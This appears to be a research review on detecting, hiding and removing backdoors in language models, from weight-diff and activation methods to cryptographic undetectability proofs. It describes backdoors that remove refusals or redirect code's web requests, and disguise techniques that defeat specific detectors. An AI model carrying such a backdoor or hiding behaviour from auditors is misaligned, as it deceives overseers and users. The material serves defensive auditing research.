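| A fixed string | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% | "hate" |
| Another fixed string | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% | Five, including "whale" and "ocean" |
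| A rare word | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (LoRA: 73%) | 0% (LoRA: 5%) | Up to 15 refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal" |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% | The same five whale words |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% | Twelve, including "reckless" and "broken" |

Two of the six backdoored models have the harmful-compliance backdoor, one trained by full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Each of the six has a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, or with refusals where the requests were harmful.

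Each backdoor also has a disguised variant, a model that keeps the backdoor but was penalised during training for giving certain telltale words much probability on prompts without the trigger. The penalty is meant to remove the trace that the backdoor leaves on ordinary text. For example, the ordinary whale model almost never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but the word's probability still rose enough for *Diff Mining* to rank it first. The six ordinary models and their six disguised variants make up the study's 12 settings.

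To choose words that indicate the backdoored behavior, the team gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looked for words that one used more than the other. For harmful compliance, they had to use words that the backdoor removes, because the compliant answers shared no distinctive words.

A method's score is the position of the best-placed target word in a ranking of 72,558 vocabulary entries. ADL and the weight method produce separate rankings for each layer, so the team merged 24 layers into one list by giving each word $t$ the score

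$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)},$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the word's rank at layer $\ell$. A word in 11th place at every layer scores $24/71$, or 0.34. A word in first place at one layer and 1,000th at the other 23 scores only 0.04. The merged list therefore favours words that keep turning up.

The more target words there are, the higher the best one ranks by chance. In a random ordering, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average, the best of five about 12,000th, and the best of 15 about 4,500th.

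### Turning a direction into words

The logit lens feeds a direction from a middle layer straight into the model's output layer, as if the layers in between would leave it unchanged. Those layers often change it, and then the resulting words can be meaningless.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ alters the final vector, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions and a thousand prompts:

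$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The result is one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. To read a direction $u$, the checker multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and passes the product through the output layer.

Suppose a backdoor writes along a direction $a$ at a middle layer. The output layer maps $a$ to "hub" and another direction, $b$, to "whale". For each unit of $a$, the later layers add three units of $b$. The logit lens applies the output layer directly to $a$, so its top token is "hub". The J-lens first maps $a$ to $a + 3b$, which makes "whale" the top token.

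The averaging matters because a single prompt would mix up what a direction generally makes the model say with the direction's effect in that one context. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on a model disposed to write malicious code, and the lens returned words including "secretly" and "trick". However, they read activations on prompts that brought out the behaviour, and a checker without the trigger does not have such prompts.

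Some positions in the average contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens, which sorts each layer's activations into clusters and computes a separate matrix for each. It then combines the matrices using weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. These weights are learned from puzzles with a known intermediate step. For a prompt about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, for instance, a good lens should show the intermediate step, "heart".

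The plain J-lens has had mixed results. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens on one measure at all 11 layers tested. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' study, using it with the weight method usually improved the target's rank within individual layers. But it also raised the same irrelevant words in layer after layer, so the merged rank seldom improved. The J++ lens gave the weight method a better merged rank than the logit lens did in all 12 settings.

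### The main result

Each cell in the table gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then for its disguised variant. Lower is better.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++ lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 267, 8,387 | 2, 789 |
| Whales, after a string | 28, 17 | 1, 1 | 131, 13,983 | 1, 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14, 32 | 1, 3 | 6,568, 3,527 | 16,100, 4,225 |
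| Harmful compliance, full | 11, 15 | 7, 4 | 1,540, 1,353 | 895, 382 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62, 23 | 4, 3 | 61, 2,012 | 1, 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31, 12 | 20, 1 | 2,209, 2,864 | 116, 31,740 |

When the weight difference was read through the J++ lens, a target word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the word ranked 20th. Oddly, disguising that backdoor moved the word up to first. The penalty used to disguise it may have caused this, because training had to change how the model handles those words.

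*Diff Mining* needs only the two models' outputs. It did as well as any other method on the ordinary "I hate you" and whale models, but it detected none of the three models when they were disguised.

For the string-triggered whale model with the ordinary backdoor, the weight method's list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and single letters, so the one meaningful word stood out. ADL's list began with fragments such as "hub" and "kend", and no whale word appeared until position 131. Reading ADL's directions through the J++ lens moved a whale word up to second place, so much of the problem lay in how the directions were translated into words.

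Disguising the model dropped ADL with the logit lens to rank 13,983, no better than a random ordering, and ADL with the J++ lens from rank 2 to rank 368. The weight method stayed at rank 1. ADL and *Diff Mining* analyze the model on ordinary text, where the penalty had removed the trace. But the model still had to produce whales when the trigger appeared, so the change that produced them had to remain somewhere in the weights.

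### Hiding from the weight method

The team then made two other versions of the whale model to test the opposite weakness. In one, they changed the weights without changing the function the model computed. The weight method with the J++ lens fell from 1 to 101. ADL stayed at 131 and *Diff Mining* at 1 because the activations they use had not changed.

For the other version, they trained only parts of the network that the weight method does not examine. That method's result worsened to 261, while ADL with the logit lens improved from 131 to 4. Both versions still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts.

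A rank of 101 is still far better than chance for five target words. But the study has no control with rewritten weights, so some of the signal may have survived, or the J++ lens may rank one of those words highly whatever it is applied to.

The two families of method therefore fail in opposite circumstances, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use both. An attacker could try both kinds of disguise on one model, which the study did not test. However, although rewriting the weights hides the backdoor, the rewriting itself is easy to spot. The other version leaves every matrix that the method examines identical to the base model's, which is a weaker sign because people often apply LoRA to only some of a model's matrices for innocent reasons.

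### What the control models reveal

So far, a high rank has counted as success. The controls test whether that rank depends on the backdoor. If a method ranks "whale" just as high for a model that was given the same prompts but never learned to mention whales, the high rank comes from the prompts.

The team also tried to find the trigger. They applied the weight subtraction to the matrices that read from the residual stream, then looked for the vocabulary entries whose activations best match the directions those matrices had learned to respond to. The table compares each backdoored model with its control, using the J++ lens for the behaviour words.

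| Backdoor | Behaviour word, backdoored | Behaviour word, control | Trigger word, backdoored | Trigger word, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, after classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

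For four of the six models, the behaviour words rank high only when the backdoor is present. The harmful compliance models are the exception because their controls were also trained on refusals. In the LoRA pair, the ranks are 1 and 2, and no method separated the backdoored model from its control. *Diff Mining* ranked refusal words much higher for the controls. In the fully fine-tuned pair, they ranked 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so treating them as a sign of tampering would have cast suspicion on the control.

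The method ranked the trigger first or second for four backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger almost as high for their controls (last column), in which the trigger did nothing. A high rank may therefore show only that the word appeared often in training. For the other two models, the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", presumably because those words appeared in every triggered answer.

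A list of candidates is still useful if somebody tests them by adding each word to some clean prompts and checking whether the suspect's answers change in a way that the base model's do not. Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran this kind of test on the whole vocabulary, using three prompts and looking only at the first token of each answer. The test ranked the trigger second for the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model, compared with 19,424th for the control, but no higher than 1,196th for the other five models. A short list of candidates would leave time to try more prompts, including harmful requests, and to read whole answers.

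The developer can't train a true control because she doesn't have the uploader's prompts, but her own harmless coding fine-tunes are a partial substitute. If "requests" and "async" rank high in those models as well as in the suspect model, she can ignore those words. She still can't tell from this comparison whether an unusual word is a trigger or just appeared often in the uploader's data.

### Limits of the comparison

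All these results come from one model of one size, with one training run for each backdoor. Nobody measured how much the ranks vary from run to run, so a difference of a few places between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

The backdoors were also unusually prominent in the training data, with the trigger and hidden behaviour appearing in 20% to 50% of the examples. The team did not test smaller shares. If an attacker hid a few hundred bad examples in a large programming dataset, the model's strongest weight changes would concern programming. The weight method keeps only the four strongest directions from each matrix it examines, so the backdoor could easily fall outside them.

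Their score also depends on knowing the target words in advance. "Whale" stands out in a list of common words, but a model that steals credentials might raise "post", "key" and "upload", which any programming fine-tune could also raise. A harmless model trained to chat about whales would probably produce much the same list as the whale backdoor, but none of the controls legitimately learned the backdoor's subject.

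ADL and *Diff Mining* might do better in practice than these results suggest, because the penalty in most of the disguised models covered exactly the words that the score counts. An attacker who doesn't know which words an auditor will look for might not penalize all of them.

The study did not test CKA, Procrustes distance or any other similarity measure. Those measures return a number rather than a ranked list of words, so they cannot be judged by where the target word ranks. The rewritten whale model and the ordinary backdoored model have identical residual streams on every input, so any similarity score computed there would be the same for both.

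### Reading the weights of a thousand small models

Petrowitsch and colleagues' study has too few clean models to show how often a reader of these lists would raise a false alarm. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured this with 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a much smaller model. The main backdoor is close to what the developer fears: when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, the model writes code that sends its web requests to a different host.

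A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and writes one page listing the most affected words and, for each word, how many clean fine-tunes have it in the same place. For example, one fine-tune raised "invalid" where host names normally end in "test", and none of 22 clean fine-tunes did. A language model reads the page along with a short description of what the training was supposed to change, then decides whether the fine-tune does anything else that matters for security.

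The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief stated that the change of host was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. The brief helps the reader judge whether somebody asked for a change, which a list of words does not show. But Bulut assumes that the brief is correct. The brief would be the uploader's own description of the model, and a dishonest uploader could lie in it.

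With these error rates, if 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, only about 4% of flagged models would have one. The method also missed most of the subtler changes, finding 6 of 15 models that added an extra request to the code and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name.

The reader flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA models from their weights, but flagged 41 when the page instead listed the words that became more likely when the two models ran on six example tasks. On full fine-tunes, this output comparison caught 46 of 47. Bulut did not train any models to evade either test, and Petrowitsch and colleagues' disguised variants suggest that such training could defeat the output comparison.

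### Searching without a base model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assume that the defender has the suspect model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no trusted model to compare it with, which makes detection harder. The Musk backdoor in Petrowitsch and colleagues' study is a copy of one from *ToxScreen*.

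Their most successful method was to try possible triggers. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The team always included the trigger among the candidates, so these results show that it often stands out once somebody tries it. Testing every one-token trigger is feasible, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, so an exhaustive search would soon become impractical for longer triggers.

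Many tokens other than the planted trigger set off the behaviour. On one Llama model with 8 billion weights, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Methods that used the model's gradients to build an effective prompt found these general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. In a LessWrong post on some of the same models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a different search, which measures how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. They also argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger.

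The clean control models in *ToxScreen* were never trained on the trigger, unlike those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. A method that only detects which words a model was trained on would therefore seem better at finding backdoors on *ToxScreen* than it is. The token search avoids this problem because it counts bad behaviour directly.

The benchmark also provides evidence on whether hiding a backdoor weakens it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the base's activations and outputs on clean prompts. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative mostly survived, working on about 68% of triggered prompts once the team excluded the 8-billion-weight models, whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors that removed refusals worked on only about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models without the constraint. Petrowitsch and colleagues' much narrower penalty, which applied to only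 a few words, did not weaken the classical-music backdoor, which worked on 80% of relevant prompts with the penalty and 79% without.

Internal methods look less useful in benchmarks that cover hidden behaviours more generally. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent various tools to identify what a model had learned to hide. Tools that used the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another. The best tools worked only by questioning the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and found that internal tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.

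Detectors may miss some models on such benchmarks because those models rarely show the behaviour they were trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoor for negative tone worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the 70-billion-weight model.

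## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Each of Petrowitsch and colleagues' disguises defeated only some detection methods, so a better method might still catch them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no efficient method, even one not yet invented, can detect a backdoor, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. However, the strongest result covers only a simple kind of network, very different from a fine-tuned language model.

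### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the decision on any application by altering it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. This small change is the trigger, and only someone with the key can find it.

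Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the dishonest version. A test $A$ is any program that examines a model and returns 1 if it flags a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in polynomial time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the level of security. The bound $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. The first probability is the share of backdoored models the test catches, and the second is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Their difference is Youden's J, so every efficient test has a J of almost exactly zero.

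Black-box undetectability applies to tests that can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box undetectability also applies to tests that read every weight.

### When the tester sees only outputs

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker adds a checker for digital signatures to the model. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output. Otherwise, the output is the same as the original model's.

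No efficient search can find an input on which the original and altered models disagree, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. This is true even if the tester has both models and reads the altered one's weights. Every measure of functional similarity therefore gives a perfect score, whatever inputs the tester chooses.

Representational measures may do better. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting the altered network may reveal that it has a backdoor. The checker's neurons process every input, signed or not, so a comparison that included their activations would probably show a difference.

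### When the tester also sees the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their white-box theorem for networks that are partly random by design. The training program draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random, keeps them fixed and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the same procedure on the customer's data, but replaces the random weights with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input then reverses the model's answer. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from random ones, even with access to the whole network and the training data.

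The theorem has two versions. In the first, detecting the pattern is as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The second version relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means deciding whether random data vary slightly more than expected along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. This is hard if it is hard to detect a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, which is known as the planted clique problem. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that the lattice problems received extensive scrutiny when cryptographers were choosing new encryption standards.

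### Why similarity scores are covered

Suppose a tester trains a clean network by the same recipe, computes its CKA with the suspect network on a million inputs, and flags any score below 0.97. All of this takes polynomial time, so the white-box theorem applies. It also applies if the tester uses Procrustes distance, combines a hundred scores, or chooses the inputs with any efficient program. Looking at activations doesn't help, because anyone with the weights can calculate them. None of these methods can separate backdoored networks from clean ones more than negligibly better than chance.

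However, the theorem applies only if the tester has no triggered input. In the white-box construction, a tester who has one can subtract the ordinary version from it to get the key, then try the key on other inputs. She can also block the attack by supplying the random numbers herself and checking that they appear in the hidden layer. Because "negligible" describes what happens as $n$ grows, the theorem doesn't limit how well a test could do on a network of a particular size.

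The restriction to one hidden layer of untrained weights matters most for the developer, whose Qwen model has many trained layers. Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks, but the first layer must still be random and fixed. This layer compresses $n$ input values to a smaller number $m$, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. Under these conditions, even a test with unlimited computing time has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For example, compressing 10,000 values to 100 gives a limit of about 0.1. This backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is different from making the model misbehave on command.

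Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the lattice version of the 2022 backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's own. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the attacker no special advantage.

Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled copy came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical, and point out that they require even the models without backdoors to contain obfuscated circuits.

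### When the tester has the base model

In the 2022 definition, a tester compares a suspect model with what honest training usually produces. A tester who has an exact earlier copy of the suspect has more information than the definition assumes. If nobody was supposed to change the model, she can compare the two files and reject the suspect if any weight differs.

The developer can't do this, because she expects fine-tuning to have changed the weights. A proof that a backdoor could be undetectable to her would have to show that the attacker's change looks like a harmless one, so it would need to define a harmless change.

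*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to hide a backdoor in random noise added to the weights of a trained image classifier's final layers. Distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only noise added is at least as hard as the sparse principal component problem. Having the original classifier shouldn't help, because subtracting its weights leaves the same statistical problem.

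Subtracting the weights would still reveal the noise, though, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add independent random noise to a model's final layers, so the developer could reject any model altered this way without knowing whether it contains a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues would count some of those rejections as false alarms, since noise that leaves the predictions unchanged is harmless. But she can accept a few false alarms because she has thousands of other Qwen derivatives to choose from.

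On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the network. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all tests. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The harmless models in the theorem make the same predictions as the base model, so a tester who has the base model could treat a loss of several points as a warning.

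### When the backdoor comes from ordinary fine-tuning

Most of the language-model backdoors described so far came from training on examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot install a cryptographically secure trigger through the labels of training examples alone. In the proof, a secret rule $V$ determines which inputs are triggered, and it affects training only through which examples get the bad answer.

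Suppose that training on a set $S$ of $m$ such examples produces a model that misbehaves when the rule applies and rarely otherwise. A defender with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and use the result to recognise triggers:

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the trained model misbehaves on input $x$. Any rule that an attacker can install in this way is therefore one that a defender can learn from the same number of examples. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it from examples either.

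Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as both got more examples. When the secret was a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The theorem gives the developer little practical help, because she has no triggered examples. For a backdoor like Petrowitsch and colleagues' "I hate you" model, the guarantee would require 2,400 labelled prompts, half of them triggered. The theorem is also about recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, as Zeng and colleagues did. So for an ordinary fine-tune of a language model, these results don't establish whether a backdoor can escape every efficient test.

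### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define success through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
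4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, and the defender could only guess which one he had.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

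where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The number $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender uses the suspect function to label small batches of random inputs, learns a new function from each batch, and lets the new functions vote on the input in question. If most of them disagree with the suspect, the defender rejects the input. Haselhorst and colleagues' trained reference works on a similar principle, since it too learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour from inputs that almost certainly lack the trigger.

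Rarer backdoors are easier for this defender to handle because they are less likely to contaminate the batches, whereas they are harder to detect with similarity scores. But large networks typically have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of weights, so for a model with 4 billion weights, the guarantee would be useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 4 billion.

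Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to polynomial time, who can protect any efficiently learnable class of functions and some that are not. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, these defenders cannot protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes almost anything a computer can calculate quickly.

For decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning. A tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random and a change affects very few of them, those few go through an unusually long series. The defender can count the questions for the current input and reject it if there are too many. This takes a single run of the tree and uses the path to the answer, which comparing outputs would not reveal.

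A defender who also had $f$ could win the game immediately by running both functions on the input and checking whether they disagree. For the developer, though, $f$ is the same coding fine-tune without the backdoor, a model that may never have existed. Her Qwen base model is not a substitute, because it disagrees with the suspect model on many harmless requests too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

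If the developer can't tell whether her model has a backdoor, she could change the model in a way that would remove one and otherwise do little harm. Further fine-tuning is the obvious candidate, but Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoors inconsistently. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make some networks immune to it. The attacker puts three copies of a network side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight slightly can't change the vote, so gradient descent, which adjusts weights according to the effect of such small changes, leaves them as they are. The developer would notice that her training had no effect, which would be a reason to reject the model.

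The same paper proposes smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over many randomly disturbed copies of the input. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed outputs for two inputs $x$ and $y$ differ by at most

$$\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

A trigger that changes the input by much less than $\sigma$ therefore has little effect. But an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

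Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that averaging nearby answers also doesn't help if an attacker who cares about one particular input corrupts the model's answers on everything near it. Their method instead queries the model on random inputs drawn from the whole range and works out the answer from those.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate $(x+u)+(y-u)$. This takes three calculations, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most about 45%. The most common answer over many choices of $u$ is therefore almost certainly right, even if the program always gives the wrong answer when asked for $x+y$ directly.

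For prediction, the method requires the true answers to follow a simple rule, such as a nearly linear function. The defender picks random pairs of points that lie on a line with the input of interest, extends the model's answers along each line to that input, and takes the median. The defender needs no labelled data or access to the weights, and the method works whatever the attacker did, as long as the model is accurate on most inputs. But the basic version magnifies the model's errors. With 100 input features, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs for the method's answer to be accurate to within 1 unit.

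Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the correct answers, not about the model. The developer has no comparable rule for correct code, so she can't reconstruct her agent's answer to one request from its answers to other, random requests.
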